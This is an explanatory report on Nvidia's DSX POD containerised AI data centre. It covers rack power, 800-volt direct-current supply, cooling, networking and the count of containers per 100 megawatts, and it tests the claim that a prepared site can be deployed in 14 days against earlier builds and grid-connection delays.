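# Nvidia's DSX POD: factory-built AI data centers in containers

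## What Nvidia announced in Berlin, and the terms needed to follow it

DSX POD is a design for an AI data center that arrives at its site in containers. Nvidia, the American maker of AI processors, announced it on 21 October 2026 at its GTC conference in Berlin. Partner companies install Nvidia's Vera Rubin computers, cabling and cooling pipes in the containers at a factory, then test the assembled system before shipping it. Meanwhile, the customer readies a "prepared site", with foundations, power, cooling and network connections in place before the containers arrive.

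Nvidia's main claim is that deployment time at a prepared site could fall from six months to as little as 14 days (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Says AI Factory Deployment Could Take As Little As 14 Days*, 2026). Nvidia also said in Berlin that its power-management software can produce the same AI output with up to 30% less power, and estimated that its cooling method could save 54 million liters of water a day across two gigawatts of data centers (Patrizio, *Nvidia's Berlin GTC*, 2026).

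Of these three claims, only the 14-day claim depends on the containers. The power and water figures belong to DSX, Nvidia's wider platform of designs and software for AI data centers, and an operator could use the same software and coolers in an ordinary building.

Partners plan to start delivering in early 2027. EconoTimes gives that date, and so does a Chinese news report, IT之家's *黄仁勋发布AI“预制工厂”DSX POD* (2026), though both are relaying Nvidia's own schedule and neither confirms it independently. (Nvidia also used the conference to launch OpenShell, a design for running AI agents.)

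### Who designs, who builds

A reference design is a tested set of specifications that other companies use to build their own products. Nvidia sells the chips and publishes the design. Its partners handle manufacturing, regional engineering, customization, deployment and support, according to a technical post published on the day of the announcement (Nvidia, 2026). The first containers are to come from the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn's plant in Houston, according to Nvidia's page on the DSX platform. The 14-day figure is therefore Nvidia's, but other companies will do the work.

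Nvidia has a financial interest in how quickly data centers are built. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia turns the AI factory into a product*, reports a calculation that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made on stage. A one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $50 billion and should bring in roughly $40 billion a year, so a three-month delay costs about $10 billion in revenue. Kerravala makes clear that the estimate is rough. It assumes that buyers are waiting for all of the output from the first day. It also counts postponed revenue as lost, which is right only to the extent that the machines age or customers go elsewhere during the wait. Still, even a much smaller loss would explain why a company that sells processors cares how quickly others build data centers.

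Nvidia calls such a data center an "AI factory", and its product is tokens. A token is the unit of text or other data that an AI model reads or produces, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Operators measure output in tokens per second. Nvidia contrasts AI factories with traditional data centers, which mainly store, retrieve and serve information. The contrast is partly marketing, since both are buildings full of computers, but they also differ physically, and those differences cause most of the difficulty of building an AI factory.

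### What an AI data center contains

Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, which draws on a design guide from August 2026, describes an example of a full-size conventional site in the 250-megawatt class. The site covers 157 acres, and its building has 972,500 square feet of floor space and holds 1,536 racks, which are metal cabinets that hold computers in stacked trays. The racks contain 110,592 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once and do most of the computation for training and running AI models.

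Electricity reaches the site on transmission lines at more than 100,000 volts. A substation steps it down to 34,500 volts, and switchgear distributes it across the campus. Batteries can be installed at the same point to smooth out sudden swings in demand from AI computing, because grids and generators are suited to steady loads. Standby generators provide backup power for the central network equipment and its cooling.

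Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. Liquid flows through metal plates pressed against the processors and carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit, a set of pumps and heat exchangers that keeps the racks' liquid separate from the building's water. The building's water carries the heat outdoors to dry coolers, fan-driven radiators that evaporate no water. The example site also has chillers, or large refrigeration machines, and needs some air cooling for equipment that the liquid does not reach.

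Optical fiber joins the halls into a single cluster. Nvidia's design limits each link in this network to 500 meters, so the designers arrange the halls in an H when a long single-story plan would exceed that limit. Storage systems hold the data. Control software runs the pumps and electrical gear, and other software assigns computing jobs to processors. DSX Exchange, another part of the platform, passes signals between the two kinds of software.

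A container can supply only some of the items on this list. The site's owner still has to provide the substation and the transmission line.

### Why the rack is hard to install

The computer at the center of DSX POD is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack in which 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera central processors work as one machine. An ordinary server cools itself with fans, draws modest power and can work alone, so technicians can add servers one at a time. The NVL72 does not come in units that small. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, the unit of computing is now the rack, where it used to be the chip or the server.

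Installers have to handle a rack that Nvidia says weighs about 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes) and has 1.3 million components. At the back, 5,000 copper cables totaling more than two miles link the GPUs through nine trays of switches. Nvidia says each GPU can exchange 3.6 terabytes of data a second with the others, or about 260 terabytes a second for the whole rack. Coolant enters at up to 45°C, warm enough that in many climates outside air can cool it again without refrigeration.

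The building therefore needs floors that can bear the load, clean and leak-free pipework at every rack, and heavy electrical connections. Published figures for the power per rack differ. Nvidia's facilities overview lists a design rating of 330 kilowatts for the NVL72 cabinet, while *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from Supermicro, which builds these systems, sizes the liquid cooling at 227 kilowatts per rack. For a hundred racks, the totals would be 33 megawatts and about 23 megawatts.

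In the 250-megawatt example, the computing halls have 240 megawatts for 1,536 racks, or about 156 kilowatts per rack, including cooling machinery. That is less than half the 330-kilowatt maximum rating of a Vera Rubin rack, so the example cannot describe a site full of Vera Rubin racks all running at that maximum. A figure for "power per rack" can refer to the rack's maximum, the capacity a designer has reserved for it, or what it draws on a given day.

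The power draw also changes very quickly when thousands of GPUs start or stop a calculation together. The NVL72 has capacitors that store 400 joules per GPU to smooth these swings, which Nvidia says lowers peak current by up to 25%. The full rack stores 28,800 joules, which would power it at 330 kilowatts for less than a tenth of a second, so the capacitors can reduce brief spikes but can't make up for a weak power supply.

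Nvidia has already moved much of the assembly into factories. The 5,000 cables come in four cartridges that suppliers assemble and check in advance. The computing trays no longer have internal cables or hoses, which Nvidia says cuts the time to assemble a tray from nearly two hours to five minutes. Much of the remaining work is between the racks: network cabling, pipes, power feeds and testing everything together.

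In a conventional project, as Nvidia describes it, teams choose the site, design the power and cooling, lay out the halls, and install racks and cables. Only then can they test the network and bring the cluster up in stages. A late delivery or a badly fitted part delays the steps that follow. DSX POD moves much of this work to a factory, where it can proceed while another crew pours foundations and brings in power at the site. Nvidia argues that AI racks make prefabrication harder, because the partner must keep weight, cooling, power and cabling within specification both in the factory and during transport by road or sea. It does not present prefabricated data centers as new, and it describes conventional construction as still an important option.

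### From Omniverse DSX to DSX POD

The name DSX is about a year older than the container design. In October 2025 Nvidia introduced Omniverse DSX, a data center blueprint. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces reference design for gargantuan gigawatt scale Omniverse DSX data centers* describes it as combining engineering data and simulation for sites from 100 megawatts to several gigawatts. Builders would work on a "digital twin", a detailed computer model of the planned site, before committing to the real one. Nvidia presented this as a way to shorten design cycles and check infrastructure before deployment.

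On 16 March, at its conference in San Jose, Nvidia (2026) tied the blueprint to a particular generation of hardware by releasing the Vera Rubin DSX reference design, which covers computing, networking and storage and includes guidance on power, cooling and controls. It came with software, including DSX Flex, which adjusts a data center's power draw in response to the grid. Vertiv, a maker of power and cooling equipment, was already using Nvidia's blueprint to develop its own prefabricated data center product, according to the same announcement.

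Nvidia grouped all of this under the name "DSX platform" at GTC Taipei and the Computex trade show in May and June 2026. GamesBeat's *Nvidia DSX gives infrastructure builds a formula to create AI factories* lists two additions. DSX MaxLPS manages power so that more GPUs fit within a fixed power limit, and the 30% claim in Berlin refers to it. DSX OS is software for running the finished data center.

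DSX POD followed in October. Everything before it helped companies plan, build or operate a data center on the customer's land. DSX POD specifies a unit that a manufacturer can build repeatedly and transport by truck. Because the product is narrower, claims about it are easier to check.

### Two similar names

The Vera Rubin POD is different from DSX POD, although both contain Vera Rubin racks. Nvidia uses the name for computing equipment, not containers. It is a group of 40 racks that work together as one supercomputer. The racks are of five types, which are the NVL72 and racks that hold accelerators for fast responses, general-purpose processors, storage and network switches. The group has 1,152 Rubin GPUs, equivalent to 16 NVL72 racks. A DSX POD unit is smaller, with seven NVL72 racks according to Kerravala, or 504 GPUs. The "60 exaflops" figure given for a "POD" describes the 40-rack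 group.

DGX SuperPOD is older than either. DGX is Nvidia's own line of complete AI computers, and SuperPOD is a reference architecture for joining many of them into a cluster. According to Nvidia's documentation, the version based on the DGX Rubin NVL8, a smaller machine with eight GPUs, uses a repeating unit of 72 systems. In *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD Sets the Stage for Rubin-Based Systems*, Boyle calls SuperPOD the foundational design for Rubin systems in companies and research institutions. It is a forerunner of DSX POD in one respect, as a step in Nvidia's move toward selling more of the data center. Nvidia had gone from selling chips to selling boards, then whole racks, then plans for large clusters, and the container also includes part of the building.

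### What would count as evidence

The 14-day figure is a projection. It could be established by a dated record from a completed DSX POD site, running from the arrival of the containers to the first useful work. Design documents can't establish it, but they can make it more or less believable by showing how many connections a crew must still make on site. Records of other building projects can't establish it either, but they can show how long each stage has taken elsewhere, including stages the 14 days exclude because they must be finished before the containers arrive.

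Nvidia treats claims of this sort as expectations in its legal notices. At the end of its March release on Vera Rubin DSX, it warns that actual results could differ materially from its statements about benefits and performance, partly because it relies on other companies to manufacture, assemble and test its products. Such notices are routine for companies listed in the United States, so this one doesn't suggest that Nvidia privately doubts its claims. But its reliance on other companies matters more than usual here because they build the data center.

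The 30% power claim is easier to test. An engineer can run the same model on the same machines with the software on and then off, and compare the power used. A good result would be evidence about that model on those machines, but weaker evidence about the mixed work of a commercial data center. The engineer would also have to distinguish the power the equipment draws from the power the operator has reserved for it, because software can reduce the reserved power without much changing the power drawn.

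The water figure is an engineering estimate for a hypothetical two-gigawatt scale, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Says DSX Can Expand Europe’s AI Capacity Within Power Limits* (2026) points out. Its size depends on the cooling system Nvidia chose for comparison, and the arithmetic could be correct even if no such site exists. Partner announcements and delivery dates are commercial commitments, some firmer than others. They are good evidence that companies expect to sell these containers, but only deliveries will show how fast the containers go into service.

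## Inside the container: what the reference design specifies

A DSX POD container needs a power feed, a supply and return pipe for liquid, and optical fiber. It holds seven liquid-cooled racks and about 17 kilometers of cable. An Nvidia representative said the unit is fully assembled and tested, with a standard 800-volt direct-current input and pipes already in place, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (*NVIDIA научилась разворачивать ИИ-ЦОД за две недели вместо полугода*, 2026).

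### Which racks are inside

ServerNews, citing the trade publication Data Center Knowledge, reports that all seven racks are Vera Rubin NVL72s and that the container also holds networking, cooling and electrical equipment. Kerravala gives the same count. LeMagIT's *DSX Pod* (2026) also places NVL72 racks in the containers but doesn't give a number. Nvidia's DSX page refers only to "Vera Rubin-based infrastructure", which could mean any of the five Vera Rubin rack types. Nvidia designed all five to share the same power, cooling and mechanical limits, so a partner could in principle put a storage or network switch rack in one of the seven positions.

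Seven NVL72s, with 504 GPUs, is the best-supported count, but it rests on press reports, and the 17-kilometer cable figure doesn't settle the matter. Each NVL72 has more than two miles (3.2 kilometers) of copper cable at its back, so seven would have at least 22 kilometers. Either the 17 kilometers covers only the cabling that workers install around the racks, or the container has fewer than seven NVL72s. (Five would have a little over 16 kilometers.) The first explanation seems more plausible, since cabling between racks is the work that DSX POD moves into the factory.

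### From the factory floor to the first workload

*Beyond Modular* (Vincent, 2026) counts Nvidia among several companies shifting complexity away from the construction site. *Nvidia DSX POD leads modular wave* (Tu, 2026) lists installation, cabling, piping and testing as work that moves to the factory. All of that work still has to be done, and the finished product then has to withstand being transported, unlike a conventional data center.

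Nvidia publicly requires that the equipment stay within specification during transport, without stating limits for shock, tilt or temperature. It distributes its detailed Vera Rubin reference designs through a partner portal, so outsiders can check the general process but few of the tolerances.

**Layout and structure.** Nvidia lists rack layout, structural loading and service access among the problems its engineers worked on. Seven racks at 4,000 pounds each weigh 28,000 pounds (12.7 tonnes) without pipes, coolant or electrical gear. A standard 40-foot shipping container can weigh about 30 tonnes when loaded, so the total looks manageable. Supporting the racks is harder because their weight rests on small patches of floor, which must also hold when a truck brakes or a crane lifts the container. A standard container is about 2.35 meters wide inside and a rack is more than a meter deep, which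 leaves technicians little room to pull out trays at the front and reach the pipes at the back. A partner could build a wider container, but it would be harder to transport.

**Installation and cabling.** Workers anchor the racks and run the cables between them. The NVL72's cable-free trays remove some of the risk of cabling faults, but the optical links between racks are more delicate. A dusty or half-seated fiber connector may still pass a weak signal, causing intermittent errors that are harder to trace than a dead link. Nvidia's newest switches replace plug-in optical modules with optical parts built in next to the switch chip. This leaves fewer parts to work loose, but technicians still have to plug in the fibers.

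**Piping.** Each rack connects to the coolant pipes through quick disconnects, couplings that seal themselves when a technician pulls them apart. Trays in the rack catch leaks. For conventional halls, Nvidia specifies a coolant flow of at least 1.5 liters a minute per kilowatt. At that rate, an NVL72 rack rated at 330 kilowatts would need at least 495 liters a minute, and seven racks would need almost 3,500. The coolant would warm by roughly 10°C on its way through. Besides leaks, the risks include metal shavings left in a new pipe, which can clog the narrow channels over the processors, and trapped air, which can keep coolant from reaching them.

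M Computers' *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025) shows how Nvidia monitored cooling and power in its previous generation of racks. Leak detectors, flow-control valves and power-line sensors connect to a network that links the building's controls to the cluster's management software. A container would need at least as much monitoring, since a leak in a small closed box can reach neighboring racks quickly.

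**Functional test.** The partner then switches the unit on and tests it. Running all seven NVL72s at their full rating would require 2.3 megawatts of power and matching cooling at the factory for each container under test. A lighter test would find dead trays, crossed fibers and many leaks, but it could miss an electrical joint that overheats only at full load. Nvidia calls for partners to "functionally test" the unit and complete "critical validation" before shipping, which could describe either kind of test. Testing a single container can't check its links to the others.

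**Transport.** Vibration can loosen screws, pipe fittings and connectors, and seven NVL72s together have about nine million components. The coolant can also freeze. Nvidia expects many customers to use either deionized water, which freezes at 0°C, or a mixture with 25% propylene glycol, which begins to freeze at around −10°C. Partners can drain the pipes before shipping, but then the site crew has to refill them, bleed out the air and check for leaks again.

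**Placement and connection.** A crane sets the container on its foundation. If the foundation is a few centimeters out of position, rigid pipes and power conductors won't line up. The crew then connects the container to pipes that a different contractor installed, which may have dirt in them. A heat exchanger inside the container would keep the site's water away from the processors. Foxconn's container appears to have one. The version it displayed at its annual technology day combines computing racks, networking, power distribution and liquid cooling systems, according to DIGITIMES's *Foxconn extends AI strategy to data center system integration* (2026).

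**Retest and first workload.** The crew checks again for leaks and retests the electrical insulation, processors and fibers, because the journey could have invalidated the earlier results. Some features of the racks make this easier. Nvidia says that Rubin GPUs run health checks while they work, that operators can replace a switch tray while the rack is running, and that the rack can keep running with several of those trays unavailable. One switch tray damaged in transit therefore need not delay the container.

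The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported on 2 December, in *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元，预计2027年初交付* (2026), that Nvidia's "as little as 14 days" starts when the equipment arrives at a ready site. The period could end when a single container can start serving an AI model, which may be before its neighbors arrive, or when the last link is in place and a training run can span the whole site.

### Why the input is 800 volts

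Electrical current equals power divided by voltage. Racks of this kind distribute power internally at roughly 50 volts, so a 330-kilowatt rack draws about 6,600 amperes. At 800 volts, it draws about 413 amperes.

The difference matters because every conductor turns some electricity into heat, and this loss equals the current squared times the conductor's resistance. Raising the voltage 16-fold cuts the current to a sixteenth and the loss to 1/256. With a resistance of one thousandth of an ohm, a 50-volt feed would lose about 44 kilowatts, or 13% of the rack's power, while an 800-volt feed would lose 170 watts.

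That comparison overstates the new system's advantage, because nobody sends 50-volt power across a building. Conventional data centers distribute alternating current at 415 or 480 volts and convert it at the rack. A 480-volt three-phase supply delivers 330 kilowatts with about 397 amperes in each of three conductors, while the 800-volt supply needs 413 amperes in each of two. If all the conductors are the same size, the 800-volt supply loses about 28% less power, which is useful but far less than the reduction to 1/256 in that comparison.

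The saving in copper also depends on which system 800-volt direct current is compared with. For the same total amount of copper, heated to the same degree, it carries about 44% more power than three-phase current at 480 volts and 67% more than at 415. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Offers a Preview of What's Next for Gigawatt-Scale AI Factories* gives a figure of more than 150%, which must use a different baseline or include extra conductors such as neutral wires. The article also says 800 volts removes the need for 200-kilogram copper bars to feed a single rack, but this is in a discussion of Kyber, a denser rack that Nvidia plans for later systems. The case for 800 volts gets stronger as racks draw more power.

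An 800-volt system can also convert the supply to direct current in one place outside the racks. Every data center needs this conversion because chips run on direct current. Nvidia expects the system to use energy more efficiently, require less material and leave room to grow, and notes that the electric vehicle and solar industries already use 800-volt direct current.

The site owner has to provide the supply or hire someone who will. In the conventional campus that Nvidia described in August, transformers step the power down from 34,500 volts to 480 volts of alternating current, which a container with an 800-volt direct-current input can't use. The site needs a rectifier to turn alternating current into direct current, with a capacity of about 2.3 megawatts per container plus some margin. It also needs direct-current switchgear, cables to the container, and equipment to detect current leaking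 to ground. The switchgear is more demanding than the ordinary kind because direct current doesn't drop to zero by itself. Alternating current does so 100 or 120 times a second, which helps a circuit breaker put out the arc that forms when it opens. Inside the container, more converters have to lower the 800 volts to the level the trays use.

Few existing sites are likely to have all this. Nvidia says 800 volts will be an option alongside 415- and 480-volt systems, and promises to update the DSX reference design to include it. An owner who has already built to the August design would have to add the conversion equipment before a container could run.

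### How many containers make 100 megawatts

If all seven racks are NVL72s, a container has 504 GPUs and 252 CPUs. At Nvidia's rating of 330 kilowatts per rack, the racks need 2.31 megawatts. At that rate, 100 megawatts can power the racks in 43 containers, which hold 21,672 GPUs in total.

The answer depends heavily on the power figure used. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a product page from another manufacturer of these systems, lists a maximum of 240 kilowatts per rack. Supermicro sizes its cooling at 227 kilowatts per rack, but it also publishes a 5-megawatt power limit for a complete unit of 1,152 GPUs in 16 racks, which works out to 312.5 kilowatts per rack.

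| Basis | Kilowatts per rack | Megawatts per container | Containers within 100 MW | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, cabinet rating | 330 | 2.31 | 43 | 21,672 |
| Supermicro, complete unit | 312.5 | 2.19 | 45 | 22,680 |
| GIGABYTE, maximum rack power | 240 | 1.68 | 59 | 29,736 |
| Supermicro, cooling per rack | 227 | 1.59 | 62 | 31,248 |

The two lower power figures give too high a container count because they cover the NVL72 racks but omit most of the equipment around them. Pumps, fans, switches and storage draw on the same 100 megawatts. Supermicro's numbers differ by about 85 kilowatts per rack, which presumably covers this other equipment and some margin. A planner would do better to start from 43 to 45 containers, and might fit more if power-management software lets the operator reserve less than the maximum power for each rack.

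The GPU count also depends on what the seven racks hold. If two held switches or storage, a container would have 360 GPUs and 43 containers would have 15,480. The power connection might not shrink, since Nvidia designs its different racks to the same power limit.

According to ServerNews, Nvidia is aiming the design at organizations that want to bring hundreds of megawatts into service. At Nvidia's rating, 300 megawatts would require about 130 containers, each with its own foundation and connections.

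### Joining containers into one cluster

Traffic that leaves an NVL72 takes a slower route than traffic among its own GPUs. Each of the rack's 18 computing trays has eight network adapters, or 144 in all, which is two per GPU. NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72*, a specification sheet, gives the speed of an adapter as 800 gigabits a second. Two of them provide 0.2 terabytes a second in each direction, a ninth of the 1.8 that the GPU has each way inside the rack. (Nvidia's figure of 3.6 terabytes a second adds the two directions together.)

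Programmers therefore try to keep the parts of a calculation that communicate most within one rack. Keeping them within one container matters much less, because messages between racks already travel over the slower network, and that network can be just as fast between containers if the operator installs enough switches and fiber.

Seven NVL72s would need about 16 of Nvidia's Spectrum-6 switches for the first layer of a network in which every GPU can send at full speed. The racks have 1,008 adapters, and each switch has a capacity of 102.4 terabits a second, or 128 connections at 800 gigabits, so the adapters alone would fill nearly eight switches. The first layer needs as much capacity toward the rest of the cluster as toward the racks, which doubles the number. The switches also need space, power and cooling. If all seven racks in the container are NVL72s, the switches must go elsewhere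 in the container or in a separate network building. GIGABYTE sells a comparable group of eight NVL72s for ordinary data halls that includes space for switches.

At full speed, 43 containers would need the equivalent of more than 43,000 of these 800-gigabit connections to the central network. An operator can install fewer and accept slower traffic between containers. That is a reasonable choice for serving many separate users but a poor one for training a single large model. Every extra connector at a container wall weakens the light signal slightly. Nvidia limits fiber links in a conventional campus to 500 meters, and the same limit here would favor placing the network hub near the middle of the containers.

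The containers fit awkwardly into Nvidia's existing network plans. For conventional sites, Nvidia counts GPU racks in units of 16. It offers central networks for 10, 16, 21, 32, 42, 64 or 128 units, as well as smaller ones, and tells designers to round up to the next size. Forty-three containers hold 301 racks, or 18.8 units, so under those rules the owner would buy a network for 21 units. Nvidia may well offer container customers different sizes.

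### Backup power, storage and security

Nvidia's most detailed public guidance on these subjects is for conventional buildings. The design in its facilities overview has no uninterruptible power supply (a battery system that takes over immediately when grid power fails) for the main GPU load. Batteries support the central network and some indoor cooling equipment until generators start. A power cut can therefore stop the GPUs, and a training run would have to resume from its last saved state.

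A container buyer could accept the same arrangement or pay for batteries. Batteries supply direct current, so connecting them to an 800-volt direct-current system should take fewer conversions than connecting them to an alternating-current one. A company that serves customers around the clock has more reason to buy batteries than one that trains models and can tolerate losing an hour's work.

The conventional design keeps training data and saved states in high-speed storage beside the central network, outside the computing halls. Nvidia's storage rack has the same outer form as the NVL72, so a partner might fit one in a container, but each position used for storage leaves room for 72 fewer GPUs. A separate storage building or container avoids that loss but requires more fiber.

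Spreading the computers across a yard changes how they must be secured. A conventional campus has a guardhouse, badge checks and a 24-hour security center. Containers multiply the number of doors, and some pipes and cables may run outdoors between them. The contents are also valuable. At Huang's rough figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, a 2.3-megawatt container and its share of the site would cost about $115 million.

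Nvidia says the reference design doesn't require containers, and the company still supports conventional construction and designs that crews assemble on site. It recommends DSX POD for large deployments where the priorities are a predictable schedule, repeatability and less on-site work. Partners can also adopt parts of DSX separately, so an owner could use containers only for the computing racks and put the storage, central network and security staff in an ordinary building.

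## The 14-day claim against records of construction and grid connection

Nvidia's estimated cut from six months to as little as 14 days, reported in EconoTimes' *Foxconn Puts Factory Integration at Center of AI Infrastructure Push* (2026), applies only to a prepared site. Preparing the site accounts for most of the work in a data center project and nearly all of the waiting.

### What the two figures measure

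On the day of Huang's Berlin keynote, Yicai reported that he described the 14 days as running from the start of deployment to the first tokens. In Yicai's December report, the period starts when the equipment arrives. The two versions agree only if deployment starts on arrival, which is probably what Huang meant, since the partner has to finish and test the container before then.

Nvidia's wording also leaves unclear whether the 14 days end with one working container or a whole working site. Finishing a 100-megawatt site in 14 days is a much bolder claim than finishing one container in that time. Suppose an owner has 43 containers, enough for 100 megawatts at Nvidia's rating, and hires five crews that each need 14 days per container. The crews would need nine rounds. The site would produce its first tokens on day 14, but the last container wouldn't join until day 126, about four months after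 the first one arrived. More crews or practice would shorten this.

The six-month baseline is also too short to cover the whole conventional process that Nvidia describes, which starts with choosing a site. The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* put the time to bring a data center into operation at two to three years. The six months must therefore cover a later part of the project, most likely from a finished hall with working power to a working cluster. EconoTimes reported the claim this way in October, applying both figures to a prepared site.

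On that reading, the comparison is fair in leaving site preparation out of both figures, but it still favors the container in two ways. First, "as little as 14 days" is a minimum, while six months appears to be a typical time. Second, the six months include cabling, piping and testing, which for a container happen before the 14 days begin. That factory work still takes time, though a customer can reasonably ignore it if it overlaps with work on the site.

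Nvidia has made similar claims about other products, with different baselines. Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* credits the SuperPOD design with cutting deployment "from months to weeks". Nvidia also says DSX Air, software that simulates a data center's computers and network before the hardware arrives, cuts the time to first token from weeks or months to days or hours. These figures presumably cover different stages of a project, since a SuperPOD deployment that already takes only weeks couldn't be shortened by six months. Buyers shouldn't add the savings together, and should ask what Nvidia counted in each "before" figure.

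### The case for two weeks

Nvidia's best argument is that factory work and site work can overlap. If site work takes nine months and factory work takes four, the factory work adds no time to the schedule, and the customer waits nine months plus the time to connect the containers.

Nvidia also points out that a conventional build needs specialized workers whose tasks depend on one another. Pipefitters, electricians and fiber technicians have to travel to the site, and when one group runs late, the others may have to wait or leave for another job. A factory can employ them permanently and keep spare parts and test equipment nearby. A technician who finds a dead switch tray in Houston can probably replace it that day, while the same fault at a remote site might mean waiting for a delivery.

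Repetition should also save time. The containers have standard connections, so an owner who orders a second batch can reuse the drawings, lifting plan and test procedures from the first. A crew should install its tenth container faster than its first. These are ordinary reasons why factories work faster than building sites, and they don't depend on new technology, but they don't prove that 14 days is achievable.

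Nvidia says it also built its own DGX SuperPOD, then the world's 22nd-fastest supercomputer, in three weeks in 2019. Its machines at the time were air-cooled and far easier to install than an NVL72. Nvidia was also building for itself, with its best engineers and first access to its own parts. Even so, the project makes a build time of a few weeks believable for a well-prepared team.

### How fast conventional builds have gone

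The most famous quickly built data center is the Memphis facility of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In October 2024 Nvidia announced that xAI had built the facility and its computer, with 100,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, in 122 days. Training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor.

Those 19 days are the closest thing to a direct comparison with the container claim. They start when equipment arrives and end when it does useful work, and xAI managed them without containers. Huang said in an interview at the time that a system of that size would normally take three years to plan and another year to get working after the equipment arrived. So his "normal" figure for installation was a year in 2024 and is six months in 2026, while the best conventional result was under three weeks. (The size of the project in the newer comparison is unknown, so the two baselines may not conflict.)

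xAI's Memphis site was unusual in several ways. It had been an appliance factory, so it already had a shell, a floor and road access. Its Hopper racks held 64 GPUs in separate servers that can work alone, while an NVL72 has to work as a single machine. Training could also start before every rack was in place. xAI was willing to spend heavily to save weeks. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines, which led to a dispute over air-pollution permits. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power supplier, approved 150 megawatts for the site only in November 2024, after training had begun.

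OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is a more ordinary example with newer hardware. The developer, Crusoe, began construction in June 2024. In June 2025 Oracle, which runs the computers, started delivering Nvidia GB200 racks, an earlier liquid-cooled design that also joins 72 GPUs into one machine. By 22 July OpenAI had announced that it was running early training and inference jobs there. The first racks therefore went from delivery to useful work in less than two months, after about a year of construction, but filling the whole campus took much longer.

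Judging by Memphis and Abilene, six months seems too long a baseline for reaching the first useful output. It makes more sense as the time to bring a large hall fully into service. But that should be compared with the time for a whole yard of containers, which is 126 days in the five-crew example, closer to six months than to 14 days.

A third record comes from Nscale, a British company backed by Nvidia that rents out AI computing. ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), citing the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, compares two versions of the prospectus for Nscale's planned stock market listing. The version dated 31 August listed 25,000 active accelerators at five sites. About two and a half months later, Nscale reported 50,000 at seven sites.

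That is an increase of 10,000 accelerators a month, or the equivalent of about 50 DSX POD containers over the whole period. The increase shows how much capacity Nscale switched on between two dates, but gives little indication of how long the work took. The new sites could have been under construction for a year or more, and crews may have installed many of the accelerators before August. It does show that a mid-sized company can add computing at this rate before any DSX POD exists. But Nscale will need to go faster. It plans 461,000 accelerators under its current contracts, and at 10,000 a month the remaining 411,000 would take nearly three and a half years.

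### What has to happen before the 14 days

Getting permission to build on a new site can take months, and local opposition can stop a project. In October 2026 a Virginia senator proposed a three-year moratorium on data centers across the state, which has the world's largest concentration of them, according to a headline carried by DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. In some places a container may be easier to approve than a large building, but noise and power demand can be grounds for objection to either.

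The site crew then has to lay foundations, drains, pipes and cable trenches, and install dry coolers, pumps, transformers and the equipment that supplies 800-volt direct current. Some of these items have long delivery times, which building the computers in a factory doesn't shorten. The IEA reported in 2025 that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years.

The longest wait is usually for the grid connection. Ember, an energy think tank, estimated in 2025 that data centers in Europe's main hubs (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin) waited seven to ten years on average. In northern Virginia, the utility Dominion Energy told developers in 2024 that large new sites could wait up to seven years. Both figures describe the most crowded markets, where many data centers compete for the same lines, and waits elsewhere may be much shorter. But a new transmission line takes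 four to eight years to build in advanced economies, according to the IEA.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical U.S. power plant completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting commercial operation. This figure is often cited in this debate, but data centers connect to the grid as customers, through a separate process. Long waits for generators still affect data centers indirectly, because a utility that is short of power can't promise more until new plants connect.

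In 2025, Nscale and Microsoft announced that Nscale's site at Loughton, near London, would house Britain's largest AI supercomputer, with 50 megawatts for computing at first. *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, October 2026) reported that the supercomputer couldn't get enough power from the grid and faced years of delay. Microsoft, which would have been the main tenant, has since withdrawn, according to DCD. ServerNews attributes the decision to the delays in the power supply. At Nvidia's rating, 50 megawatts would run 21 containers. If Nscale had ordered them, they could have arrived fully tested before the site had enough power to run them.

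Finally, the customer has to wait for a place in the factory's schedule. The containers need chips, memory and optical parts that every other large buyer also wants. According to ServerNews, Nvidia and its suppliers plan to increase output of the optical modules that sit next to the switch chip 15-fold by mid-2027, and to expand advanced chip packaging by more than 300% by 2028. These plans suggest that Nvidia expects demand to far exceed present capacity. Conventional builders need many of the same parts, so the shortage alone doesn't count against containers. But container buyers also need floor space, workers and test power at one of a small number of factories, and nobody yet knows how long the wait for those will be.

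### How much time a container saves

Let S be the number of months needed to prepare the site. If installation starts only when the site is ready, a conventional project takes S + 6 months. A container project takes about S + 0.5, provided that the factory finishes before the site does. The difference is always 5.5 months, so the percentage saved depends entirely on S:

| Site preparation (S) | Conventional total | Container total | Time saved |
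|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 3.5 months | 61% |
| 12 months | 18 months | 12.5 months | 31% |
| 36 months | 42 months | 36.5 months | 13% |
| 84 months | 90 months | 84.5 months | 6% |

The three-month row describes a site that already has most of what it needs, such as an existing data center campus with unused power, or a former factory or cryptocurrency mine with a large grid connection. It also covers adding a second batch of containers to a yard laid out for them from the start. An empty field that needs a new substation might take 36 months. The last row is the seven-year wait that Dominion warned of, and at such a site the method of assembly hardly affects the completion date.

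These totals are based on Nvidia's two figures, unadjusted, and on the assumption that the factory is never late. If F is the number of months from order to delivery of the containers, the container total is the larger of S and F, plus half a month. At a site that takes three months to prepare, a customer who waits six months for containers needs 6.5 months in total and saves 28%. A wait of 8.5 months eliminates the saving, assuming a conventional builder could get racks without a similar delay. Sites that are quick to prepare therefore have the most to gain in percentage terms, but they are also the most exposed to a queue at the factory. At a 36-month site, an 8.5-month wait would make no difference.

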